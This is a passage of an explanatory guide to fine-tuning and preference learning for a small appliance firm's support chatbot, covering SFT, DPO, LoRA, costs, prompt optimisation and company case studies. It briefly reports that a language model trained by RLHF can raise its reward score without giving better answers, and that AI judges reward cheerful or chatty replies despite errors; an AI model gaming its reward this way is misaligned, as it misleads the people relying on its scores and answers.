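# Choosing among fine-tuning and preference-learning methods on a small data and compute budget

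## The methods and the kinds of data they need

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing language model on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular job. An organisation may do it to make the model better at that job, or to get results from a small, cheap model that would otherwise require a large model with a long prompt. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, gives both reasons.

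Suppose a small firm that sells kitchen appliances online wants a chatbot that replies to customers more like its own support staff. It has $1,000 to spend and 300 replies written by its most experienced staff that it would like the chatbot to imitate. It also has a log of customers' chats with its current off-the-shelf chatbot.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are training methods, which adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The training data can come from another AI model's labels, feedback from customers' behaviour in their chats, the firm's own experts, or any annotators it might hire. The firm has to choose both a method and a source, and almost any source can be used with either method.

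### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Every language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of mostly web text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model given a question about the capital of France may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible continuation. An instruction-tuned model, which has been further trained to answer requests, replies that the capital is Paris.

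Instruction-tuned models also use a fixed layout, called the chat template, with special markers that identify the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. The template differs between model families, so the firm has to format its 300 replies with its chosen model's template.

Most organisations start from an instruction-tuned model because it can already hold a conversation, but many published experiments start from a base model. Teaching a base model to answer at all is a much larger change than teaching a working assistant a house style, so a result from one starting point may not carry over to the other. The starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training begins) is therefore one of the first things to look up in any experiment.

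### Demonstrations and preference pairs

A demonstration is a prompt with one answer that the model should imitate. SFT trains the model to give higher probability to each token of the demonstrated answers. The training software normally skips the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than customer questions. The firm's 300 replies are already demonstrations if the firm kept the question each one answered.

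A demonstration contains no example of what to avoid. If the current chatbot opens every message with a long apology, the 300 replies discourage this only by leaving the apology out. A preference pair includes an example to avoid, because it consists of a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In an example from OpenAI, a customer asks how to review a product. The chosen reply politely explains where to click, and the rejected one tells the customer to leave some quick stars or whatever.

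"Chosen" means only that the answer is the better of the two. Both may be right or both wrong, and Lambert notes that a model can still learn from such pairs. But the firm should be careful about reusing chosen answers as demonstrations. OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the chosen answers before DPO, which makes sense only if those answers are good enough to copy.

Comparisons are attractive because judging is often easier than writing. A support agent may need some time to write a reply about a disputed refund, but only a moment to see which of two drafts gets the refund policy wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make this point about expert demonstrations in general in *Direct Preference Optimization*. But comparisons give the model less direct guidance on what to do, as Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) describe in *Balancing the Budget*.

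### From reward models to DPO

Researchers trained models on human comparisons before they applied the method to chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of a program playing Atari games and trained the program on those choices. By 2020 researchers had used the same idea to train language models to continue text in a given style and to write summaries.

The version that became standard came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained a model called InstructGPT in three stages. The contractors first wrote demonstrations, which the team used for SFT. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as a human judge would. In the last stage,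 reinforcement learning, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way. RLHF is demanding for a small team because it involves training more than one model and generating text throughout the last stage, and Rafailov and colleagues call it complex and often unstable. A reward model also only approximates human judgement, so a language model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers. The data were expensive too, and Lambert recalls that groups working in the open could not afford budgets of $100,000 to $1 million.

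Rafailov and colleagues proposed DPO in May 2023. It trains directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against the probabilities from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A setting in the formula controls how far the model may move from that reference. The firm could collect its comparisons once, before training, much as it would with SFT. DPO spread late in 2023, when models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 did well with it. According to Lambert, who worked on both, all of these early successes depended on finding a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

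In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, Lambert (2026) describes how the largest developers later made large-scale reinforcement learning central to their recipes, in 2025, and how some now train many specialist models and merge them into one. He adds that this kind of training is quickly moving out of reach for anyone without great resources. The appliance firm is attempting something much smaller. According to Lambert, training in a light recipe for specialising a model mostly draws out abilities the model already has.

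### Who supplies the data

The table shows what each source could give the firm for each method.

| Source | SFT: answers to imitate | DPO: pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The 300 replies, each with the question it answered | A senior support agent reads two drafts of a reply and marks the better one |
| Paid annotator | Hired writers answer more customer questions, following the firm's style guide | Hired readers compare two drafts, following written instructions |
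| AI model | A stronger model writes replies to questions from the log | An AI judge compares two drafts against the firm's written criteria |
| User | Replies from the log after which the customer confirmed that the problem was solved | A customer sees two replies and picks one; or a reply that drew a complaint is the rejected answer, beside a better reply to the same question |

Making a preference pair takes two steps, writing the answers and choosing between them, and a person or a model can do either. In most of the right-hand column, a model writes both answers, even where a person chooses. "AI feedback" means that a model chooses. "Synthetic data" is broader and covers any training data whose prompts, answers or labels came from a model. The common term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" adds to the confusion because it combines the source of the feedback with a training method.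 AWS's *Customization techniques*, a help page from Amazon's cloud business, lists AI judges only under reinforcement learning, although the same judge could just as well label pairs for DPO.

Some preference pairs can be made without a judge to compare the replies. For its demonstration, OpenAI asked one model for an enthusiastic reply and a terse reply to the same customer, and marked the enthusiastic one as chosen. This method is cheap and suits a firm that knows exactly which trait it wants, but a model can learn little from the pairs beyond the contrast built into them.

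The firm's annotation budget is what it can spend on producing training data, measured in money or in number of examples. It excludes computing and staff. Raghavendra and colleagues leave out computing because human annotation costs far more for the models they study, which have under 10 billion parameters (weights). That reasoning is weaker when an AI model supplies the data for a fraction of a cent per example. They also assume that the prompts already exist, which is true for the firm because its log is full of customer questions.

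Professional annotation is hard to buy in small amounts because data vendors favour large customers. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, so a firm with $1,000 would have to use a freelancer or a crowdwork site. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to bring in people later. Training on a stronger model's answers is known as distillation. Most model licences and terms of service set rules about it, so a firm should read the ones that apply before it starts.

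Explicit feedback is a rating that users leave on purpose, such as a thumbs-up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that users seldom leave one. Because asking for ratings can also interrupt the conversation, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) turned to chat logs in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Implicit feedback is evidence of an answer's quality in what users do next, such as rephrasing the question, editing the reply or complaining. Chang and colleagues also record mouse movements and, through a webcam, where people look.

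Neither thumbs-up ratings nor complaints come as preference pairs. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, and a thumbs-up rates only one. A complaint followed by a better reply isn't a pair either, because the chatbot wrote the better reply after reading the complaint, so the two replies answer different prompts. A person or a model still has to write a good answer to the original question. Customer chats also contain names, addresses and order numbers. Ouyang and colleagues used customers' prompts only from an interface that repeatedly notified users that their data could be used for training, and they filtered out personal details first.

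### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy if they are answers sampled from the model the firm is training, and off-policy if they come from anywhere else. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the system that acts, here the language model.) Strictly, on-policy answers come from the model as it is at that moment in training. People who work on preference data use the term more loosely, and Lambert includes answers from the checkpoint where preference training starts.

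Whether the replies in the firm's log are on-policy depends on which model the firm trains. They are loosely on-policy if it fine-tunes the chatbot it already runs. If it switches to another model, they become off-policy, like most public preference datasets, which collect answers from a pool of models. The distinction matters mainly for comparisons, because models phrase things differently and a pair of the model's own drafts compares answers it would actually produce. Demonstrations do not need to be on-policy, because imitation is meant to teach the model answers it would not have given.

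The firm could also mark each of its 300 expert replies as chosen and the model's own draft as rejected. This produces 300 pairs with almost no extra work, but only the rejected replies are on-policy. The staff replies will also differ from the drafts in length, greeting and sign-off as well as in quality, and the model may learn these superficial differences first.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and during training the computer must store extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this extra storage. The method leaves the original weights fixed, adds two much thinner matrices beside each of some of the model's large matrices (tables of weights), and trains only the thin ones. The product of each thin pair is the change to the large matrix. It starts at zero, so the model begins exactly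 as it was. After training, the firm can merge the change into the original weights, which leaves the chatbot as fast as before, or keep it as a small file and swap it for another. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, such a file took up 35 megabytes against 350 gigabytes for a full copy, though the chatbot still needs the whole model to answer customers.

LoRA works with either training method. AWS offers it for both SFT and DPO, and Microsoft uses it in its hosted fine-tuning service. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. The firm would therefore need another host, or a model whose weights it can download and train on rented hardware.

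### AI judges and win rates

After training, the firm has to find out whether the new chatbot is better. Reading a few hundred replies by hand is slow, so many teams use an AI judge, a language model asked to compare or score answers. The usual technical name, *LLM-as-a-judge*, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which proposed the method for testing chatbots. The same kind of judge can also label training pairs. A reward model does a similar job, but it is trained for the task and typically returns only a number, whereas an AI judge is usually a general model following written instructions. Those instructions strongly affect its judgments. OpenAI has its judge score tone from 0 to 4, with the top mark for emojis, exclamation marks and evident empathy, so a cheerful reply might score very well even if it misstates the returns policy.

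The usual summary of such comparisons is the win rate, the share in which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. If the judge prefers the new chatbot's reply to the old one's on 60 of 100 customer questions, the win rate is 60%. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference. The figure depends on the reference answers. Ouyang and colleagues had people compare each model's answers with those of one SFT model, but another team may use answers written by people. A 60% win rate against the firm's present chatbot could well be a smaller achievement than a 45% win rate against its support staff.

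## What training costs and when it pays

Computing is usually the smallest part of what a fine-tuned model costs. Over the model's life, an organisation pays

C = na + nc + fnc + t + hw + qs + m

- *na* is the data: *n* examples at a price of *a* each.
- *nc* is the computing for the final training run, at *c* per example.
- *fnc* is the computing for the *f* runs that fail, or that the organisation discards after trying other settings.
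- *t* is testing.
- *hw* is staff time: *h* hours at a wage of *w*.
- *qs* is serving, which means running the finished model: *q* calls (requests for a reply) at *s* each.
- *m* is the cost of doing the work again when a provider retires the underlying model.

Training a new model later can cost less than training the first one, because the appliance firm could reuse its 300 replies. But pairs made from the old model's drafts would be off-policy for the new one, so the firm might have to make new comparisons.

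### The price of examples and of computing

Raghavendra and colleagues take their prices for human work from two older papers. A 2021 paper estimates $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration, and a 2024 paper reports paying Google Cloud's annotation service $0.67 per comparison. For AI work, they report their own costs from February 2025, when they paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference example to use OpenAI's GPT-4o.

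Computing is cheaper still. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) timed their LoRA runs in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* and priced them at the rental rate for graphics cards. SFT of a 1-billion-parameter model was the cheapest, at about $0.00002 per example, while DPO of an 8-billion-parameter one cost about $0.0003.

| Item | Price per example | Date | What $1,000 buys |
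|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $0.50–$1.00 | 2021 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Human comparison | $0.67 | 2024 | about 1,500 |
| GPT-4o demonstration | $0.0023 | February 2025 | about 435,000 |
| GPT-4o comparison | $0.0011 | February 2025 | about 909,000 |
| One SFT run, 1 billion parameters | $0.00002 | September 2026 | 50 million |
| One DPO run, 8 billion parameters | $0.0003 | September 2026 | about 3.3 million |

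The human prices are probably too low for expert work. If a support agent earns $40 an hour and spends ten minutes on a careful reply, the reply costs $6.67, and 300 of them cost $2,000. At that rate, the firm's existing replies are worth twice its whole budget. The GPT-4o prices come from school maths problems with short answers, so labelling long customer conversations would cost more per example. OpenAI is also about to withdraw GPT-4o from its service, so anyone budgeting now should price a small test batch with a current model.

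Hosted training services charge by the token. Together AI bills for the tokens in the training data times the number of passes over them, plus the tokens in the validation data (examples held back to check progress) times the number of checks (*Fine-Tuning Pricing*). The rate per token depends on the model size, the choice of SFT or DPO, and the choice of LoRA or full fine-tuning. Wyse, an unofficial price listing, put Together AI's lowest LoRA rate at $0.48 per million tokens in April 2026. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, gives a similar figure for Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, at $0.40 per million tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, rising to $0.44 on 17 July. Huynh, who writes for a cloud company, estimates that for a small model this is two to four times the cost of renting the hardware directly.

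At these rates, a training run would cost the firm about 20 cents if each of its 300 examples is 500 tokens long and training makes three passes, for a total of 450,000 tokens.

### When computing starts to matter

Wang and colleagues estimate that computing costs three to five orders of magnitude less than human annotation. Someone who pays $0.67 to label a comparison could train on it two thousand times before spending as much on computing as on the label.

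The gap between labelling and computing costs is much narrower with AI labels. At the GPT-4o price, 10,000 comparisons cost $11. One DPO run over them on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $3, so four runs cost more than the labels. A team can easily exceed four runs, since trying three learning rates on two datasets takes six.

In a research project, repeated training runs can cost far more than generating the data. Raghavendra and colleagues rented a GPU for $1.75 an hour and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, or about $0.000175 per example. (They report $0.00001, which looks like a mistake.) They did more than 1,000 training runs. A thousand runs of that size would cost about $1,750, compared with $23 for having GPT-4o write the 10,000 demonstrations.

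Both teams leave out engineers' time, and Wang and colleagues also leave out the search for good settings. That is reasonable in a study of how to divide an annotation budget, but it makes their figures a poor guide to what a firm will spend. A rough bill for the appliance firm looks like this, with guesses for the wage and the hours:

| Item | What the firm pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 300 replies it already has | none |
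| Training | Ten runs of 450,000 tokens at $0.44 per million | $2 |
| Testing | People compare 300 pairs of replies at $0.67 each | $201 |
| Staff | 30 hours at $40 an hour | $1,200 |
| Serving | One rented card, running all month at $1.75 an hour | $1,260 a month |

The cost of serving the model is the one most likely to surprise a small organisation. Together AI's *Pricing* explains that the company charges separately, by the minute, for a dedicated machine to run the trained model. Wyse lists such a machine at $3.99 an hour, or nearly $2,900 a month, whether or not any customers write in. Even on the cheaper card in the table, the $797 left after training and testing would run the chatbot for only about 19 days. A host that charges by the token for a custom model would suit the firm much better, and the firm should look for one before it trains anything.

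### Prompting and retrieval

The firm may not need to train a model at all. It could put its style guide and a few of the 300 replies into the prompt of an off-the-shelf model (few-shot prompting) and have a result the same afternoon.

Andrew Ng, in an undated letter titled *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, guesses that about 75% of the teams he sees fine-tuning could get good results with simpler techniques, though this is his impression from experience and not a survey finding. His reason is that fine-tuning adds the work of collecting data, training the model and deploying it. He still finds it worthwhile for three purposes. It can raise accuracy that is already high, say from 95% to 99% when a chatbot must issue refunds correctly. It can bring a small, cheap model up to the level of a large one on a narrow task. It can also teach a style of communication, which is what the appliance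 firm wants, because people have too many verbal habits to describe in a prompt. Ng has seen good results with 100 examples or fewer.

If the chatbot instead gets a fact wrong, such as the returns period, the usual fix is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The firm can then update the policy the chatbot gives by editing a document. Ng finds RAG much simpler than fine-tuning for almost any body of knowledge that the model lacks.

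RAG has limits when the model has to work within an unfamiliar system, which is much harder to look up and apply than a returns policy. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a software company that trained its own model. C3's internal system for defining data types does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of C3's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised that to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes.

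### Automatic prompt optimisation

People have traditionally improved prompts by trial and error. Software can now improve them instead, and this is the strongest alternative to a small training run because it can use the same examples without changing the model's weights.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for improving prompts. It starts by trying a simple prompt on a small batch of tasks. A function returns a score for each output and, where possible, a written comment on what went wrong. A language model then uses the prompt, outputs and comments to write a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those with the top score on at least one validation example, favouring prompts that lead on many. If it always revised the prompt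 with the best overall score, the search would tend to get stuck, because it would never develop prompts that solve a few unusual cases.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. On Qwen3-8B, the average score across six tasks was 45.2 with the original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GEPA used about 3,900 scored attempts per task on average, while GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on one task, a set of competition maths problems, by 38 to 32.

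That comparison leaves out SFT, the method the firm would try, but Databricks' *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization* includes it. The company had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extract structured records from business documents. SFT raised the score by 1.9 points and GEPA by 2.1, effectively a tie, while using both raised it by 4.8. So combining prompt optimisation with training may work better than choosing between them. This result comes from one task on one 2025 model, and Databricks helped develop GEPA and sells it in a product.

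Databricks also found that the GEPA version cost about 20% less to serve than the SFT version, but it priced the SFT version at OpenAI's higher rates for fine-tuned models. A firm that runs its own model doesn't pay that surcharge, so it can't infer much about its own savings from this result.

Prompt optimisation has since become cheaper. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, replaced GEPA's pool of prompts with a single agent that reads the failures, revises one prompt and repeats. Optimising for six public benchmarks cost $17.40 in total at October 2026 prices, against $64.50 for GEPA, and the two methods performed about equally well on most of them. Optimising for long tasks costs more. In *GEPA-Curator* (2026), GEPA runs for agents that operate websites cost $142 to $156 each. The paper's own method, which spends part of the budget choosing more informative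 tasks, did 10.1% better on average for the same money.

The gains vary by task, however. Dumitrescu and colleagues at the automation company UiPath also tried five business tasks with GPT-5. GEPA raised the score from 57% to 90% on looking up insurance claims and recommending appeals, but lowered it from 84% to 73% on answering product questions, where the team's own method raised it to 93%. For sorting customer-support requests, the task closest to the appliance firm's, neither method found a better prompt than the original, which scored 75.5%. The team ran each evaluation five times and found that the differences between methods were often within the noise, so a firm that tests a new prompt only once could easily mistake noise for an improvement.

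Some of what these methods find is also mundane. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on maths problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. A prompt written by hand gained 2 points, too few to distinguish from chance. GEPA's prompt contained an instruction to give only the final answer, in the exact format the test expected. This turned near-misses into correct answers and cut the average response time by 30%. Shorter replies are cheaper to serve, which partly offsets the cost of the longer prompts that optimisers tend to write.

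When a provider retires a model, the firm may have to redo the prompt too, though the evidence is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 mini itself. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that prompts GEPA had optimised on another model did worse than hand-written ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the optimisation costs tens of dollars on most tasks, so redoing the prompt is a smaller worry than retraining.

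None of these experiments tests whether a chatbot sounds like a particular firm's staff. GEPA is only as good as its scoring function, and an AI judge of tone is much less reliable than a check on a maths answer. For the appliance firm, the sensible order is still to write a good prompt, then spend perhaps $20 optimising it, then train the model if the replies still sound wrong. The firm will need the same test questions at every stage.

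### Breaking even

Suppose training has a fixed cost of $2,000 and saves $0.002 on every call. The number of calls needed to recover the money is

fixed cost ÷ saving per call = $2,000 ÷ $0.002 = 1,000,000

A model that has learned from example replies in training no longer needs them in the prompt. This can realistically save $0.002 per prompt, the price of 800 tokens of examples at the February 2025 rate of $2.50 per million tokens, before any discount for repeated text.

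A chatbot that answers 50,000 messages a day reaches a million calls in 20 days. If the appliance firm's chatbot answers 1,000 a day, it will take about two years and nine months, and the model may be shut down before then. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 will shut down in January 2027, after 21 months. To recover $2,000 in that time, a firm needs about 48,000 calls a month.

The calculation also assumes that the $0.002 saved per call is what remains after paying to serve the new model. If the firm instead had to pay for a card rented by the hour, at $1,260 a month, out of that saving, its 30,000 monthly calls would contribute only $60. It would need 630,000 calls a month to cover the rent, before recovering any of the $2,000.

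Databricks describes the same pattern for prompt optimisation. At 1,000 requests, optimisation is a large share of the lifetime cost. By 100,000 requests, serving accounts for most of the cost, and at 10 million the optimisation cost is no longer visible on the company's chart.

A small firm will seldom train a model to save on computing, but it has a better case if training improves the replies. Suppose each failed chat costs $5 of a support agent's time, and the firm has 200 chats a day. If training lowers the failure rate by one percentage point, the firm avoids two failures a day and recovers $2,000 in 200 days. This estimate depends on the one-point drop, which the firm can confirm only by testing.

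### Renting a fine-tuned model or holding the weights

Until 2026, the easiest way to fine-tune was to upload a file to OpenAI. OpenAI closed that service to new users on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it stopped new training jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

Customers can keep using models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the underlying model. The retirement date for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. OpenAI recommends replacing all four with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, but customers who switch would have to reproduce the old behaviour by prompting. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, which is unlikely to suit a small budget.

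OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but on 14 October it announced that it would retire these four in three months. A firm that rents a fine-tuned model should therefore keep copies of its training data and test questions outside the provider's platform and expect to need them to train and test a replacement.

The alternative is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The firm can keep the trained weights and move them to another host if the first one closes or raises its prices. Ng cites this as a clear advantage over fine-tuning a closed model. The firm would also decide for itself when to retrain, but it would have to arrange the serving.

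### Companies that trained their own models

Intercom, which sells customer-service software, published the results of such a move in September 2025. Its support agent, Fin, summarises the problem in a customer's messages before it searches for an answer. Intercom had used GPT-4.1 to write these summaries. The prompt had grown to more than 5,000 tokens of instructions and over 80 examples, much of it to identify messages such as "hi" and "thanks" that contain no problem to solve.

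Intercom split the job between two models. It trained a small classifier on 1 million examples to decide whether a message contains a problem. For the summaries, it used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on 60,000 examples from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. In offline tests, Fin could answer 63.4% of questions with the fine-tuned model, 63.3% with GPT-4.1, and 18% with Qwen3-14B before fine-tuning.

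The company then tried the summariser on live traffic for a week. The cost per transaction fell by 12.5%, the answer rate fell by 0.1 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change. The classifier had already saved another 5% but lowered the answer rate by half a percentage point.

Training only on the examples that look best can produce a model that answers too rarely. Intercom trained one variant only on conversations in which the customer had confirmed that the answer helped, and its answer rate was just 36.4%. The model had learned to write a summary when the problem was very clear and nothing when it was ambiguous.

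Intercom saved a lot because it ran this task at high volume. In *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Fergal Reid, Intercom's AI chief. Reid recalled that the task might have cost a quarter of a million dollars a month, though he wasn't sure of the figure, and said the new model saved almost all of it. At that rate, even a $500,000 project would pay for itself in about two months. The model was small, but Intercom had 200 times as many examples as the appliance firm has. Intercom did not report trying automatic prompt optimisation on Qwen, so the jump from 18% to 63.4% may overstate how much training added beyond what a better prompt could achieve.

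Intercom has since gone much further. It told VentureBeat that a later model, Apex 1.0, has hundreds of billions of parameters.

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, is another large-budget case. Lorica's account is based on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. The company first tried commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning, which made the models better at the tasks they were trained on but worse at others. It then took a Qwen model, continued its pre-training on 200 billion tokens of legal, news and other text, and put it through several further stages of training. The final run cost less than $450,000 in computing, about 1% of the roughly $40 million that Hron estimates for the whole two-year effort, which involved about 30 scientists and engineers. The resulting model handles 5 to 10% of the work in the company's legal assistant,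 mostly reviewing large collections of contracts, and commercial and smaller models do the rest.

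## Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred or thousand examples

SFT trains a model to predict a demonstrated answer one token at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₖ, training reduces a number called the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token of the demonstrated answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss when *p* is close to 1, and much more as *p* falls toward 0.

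Suppose a customer asks the appliance firm how long they have to return a kettle, and the reply in the training set is "Thirty days, hun". The real limit is 14 days, and only one member of staff calls customers "hun". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, training might change the loss like this:

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
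| Thirty | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| days | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| , | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| hun | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Total | | 7.47 | | 1.11 |

The upward push on each token is proportional to 1 minus its current probability. "Hun" therefore gets the strongest push, at 0.99, followed by the wrong number, at 0.80. The formula applies equally to mistakes and facts, and to one person's habits and the house style. Proofreading 300 replies at a minute each would cost the firm $200 in staff time at $40 an hour, and is probably the best use of that money.

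### What a small set can teach

The idea that a small set is enough comes mostly from *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran SFT on a 65-billion-parameter base model with 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit story-writing forum, and put together the other 250 by hand. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated its answer as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 demonstrations from another dataset. To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what kind of answer to give.

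LIMA's test relied on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and a preference test can rank models differently from an accuracy test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the maths test and the maths version 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84% of the time, favouring their chatty style despite the wrong sums.

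The same team sorted the errors models made after training on 100, 1,000 and all 7,500 maths examples. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off by 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Overall scores followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where *P* is the score, *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplied the score by about the same factor. So a few hundred examples may well be enough to teach a greeting, a tone or a fixed layout, but a firm that wants its chatbot to calculate partial refunds correctly will probably need more.

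*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defends the hypothesis more carefully. It measures the information needed to adapt a model as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights. The tasks covered maths, translation and instruction following, and programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong scores on some of them. Base models typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, while post-trained models needed far less. This is a good reason for the firm to start from an instruction-tuned model. But the measure leaves out the data and effort needed to find the program, so these results don't show that 300 examples will be enough.

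Small training sets work worst for teaching new facts, and including new facts can make the model less accurate on facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a clean test for this. Researchers sort questions by whether the model already knows the answer, train it on a mixture of known and unknown facts, then test it on known facts held out of training. If accuracy on these falls, the model has lost knowledge it had. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial biographies, training on unknown facts cut accuracy on one test set by more than half, and that accuracy fell further as the share of unknown facts grew.

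*Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of limiting training answers to what the model has already learned. The firm has an easier option. If a support reply mentions the warranty on a particular toaster, the firm can put the warranty text in the training prompt, as a retrieval system would when the chatbot is running. This trains the model to use that text from the prompt, so it doesn't need to memorise it.

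Demonstrations are also a weak way to teach a model which of several acceptable answers is better, because they include no worse answer for comparison. But in later budget experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues found that SFT outperformed preference training below 1,000 examples, so SFT is the natural starting point for the firm.

### Choosing the examples

Zhou and colleagues tested why LIMA's data was effective by training a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of 2,000 examples and having GPT-3.5 grade the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Training on varied Stack Exchange questions also led to higher grades than training on wikiHow articles, whose prompts nearly all begin with "how to", although the two sites differ in other ways. Adding more examples without adding variety helped very little.

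LIMA's training set paired widely varied questions with answers in a uniform tone. The firm could do the same by grouping its log into topics such as returns, faults and delivery, checking that the 300 replies cover those topics, and editing the replies into one style.

Software can select training examples from a large pool. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared nine approaches by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 10,000 examples selected from 200,000. Random selection averaged 40.9 across seven tests. Selecting the examples the model predicted least well averaged 34.2, probably because text that is hard to predict is often of poor quality.

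The best method, RDS+, averaged 46.4. It starts with tens to hundreds of examples of the target task and converts each into a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity. It does the same for every example in the pool, then selects the closest remaining match for each target example in turn, so that no single kind of request dominates. With 5.8 million examples to choose from, RDS+ rose to 50.5, while several other methods got worse.

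Newer papers report that training on a selected subset can beat training on the full dataset. In *H-MSAE* (2026), training on 50,000 examples selected from a pool of 939,000 beat both random selection and the full pool. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it in nearly every test. These results are more relevant to big public datasets, which contain many unhelpful examples, than to 300 replies written by experienced staff. The firm has few examples to discard, but it could use a method like RDS+ to find customer questions that its staff have not yet answered.

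Selecting only the top-scoring examples can also make a set too narrow, as Intercom found when its summariser learned to stay silent on ambiguous messages. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) tests a mixture of half top-scoring and half random examples. The mixture did better in three of five instruction-tuning set-ups and worse in the other two, so it is an easy precaution that may not help.

### Few examples many times, or more examples once

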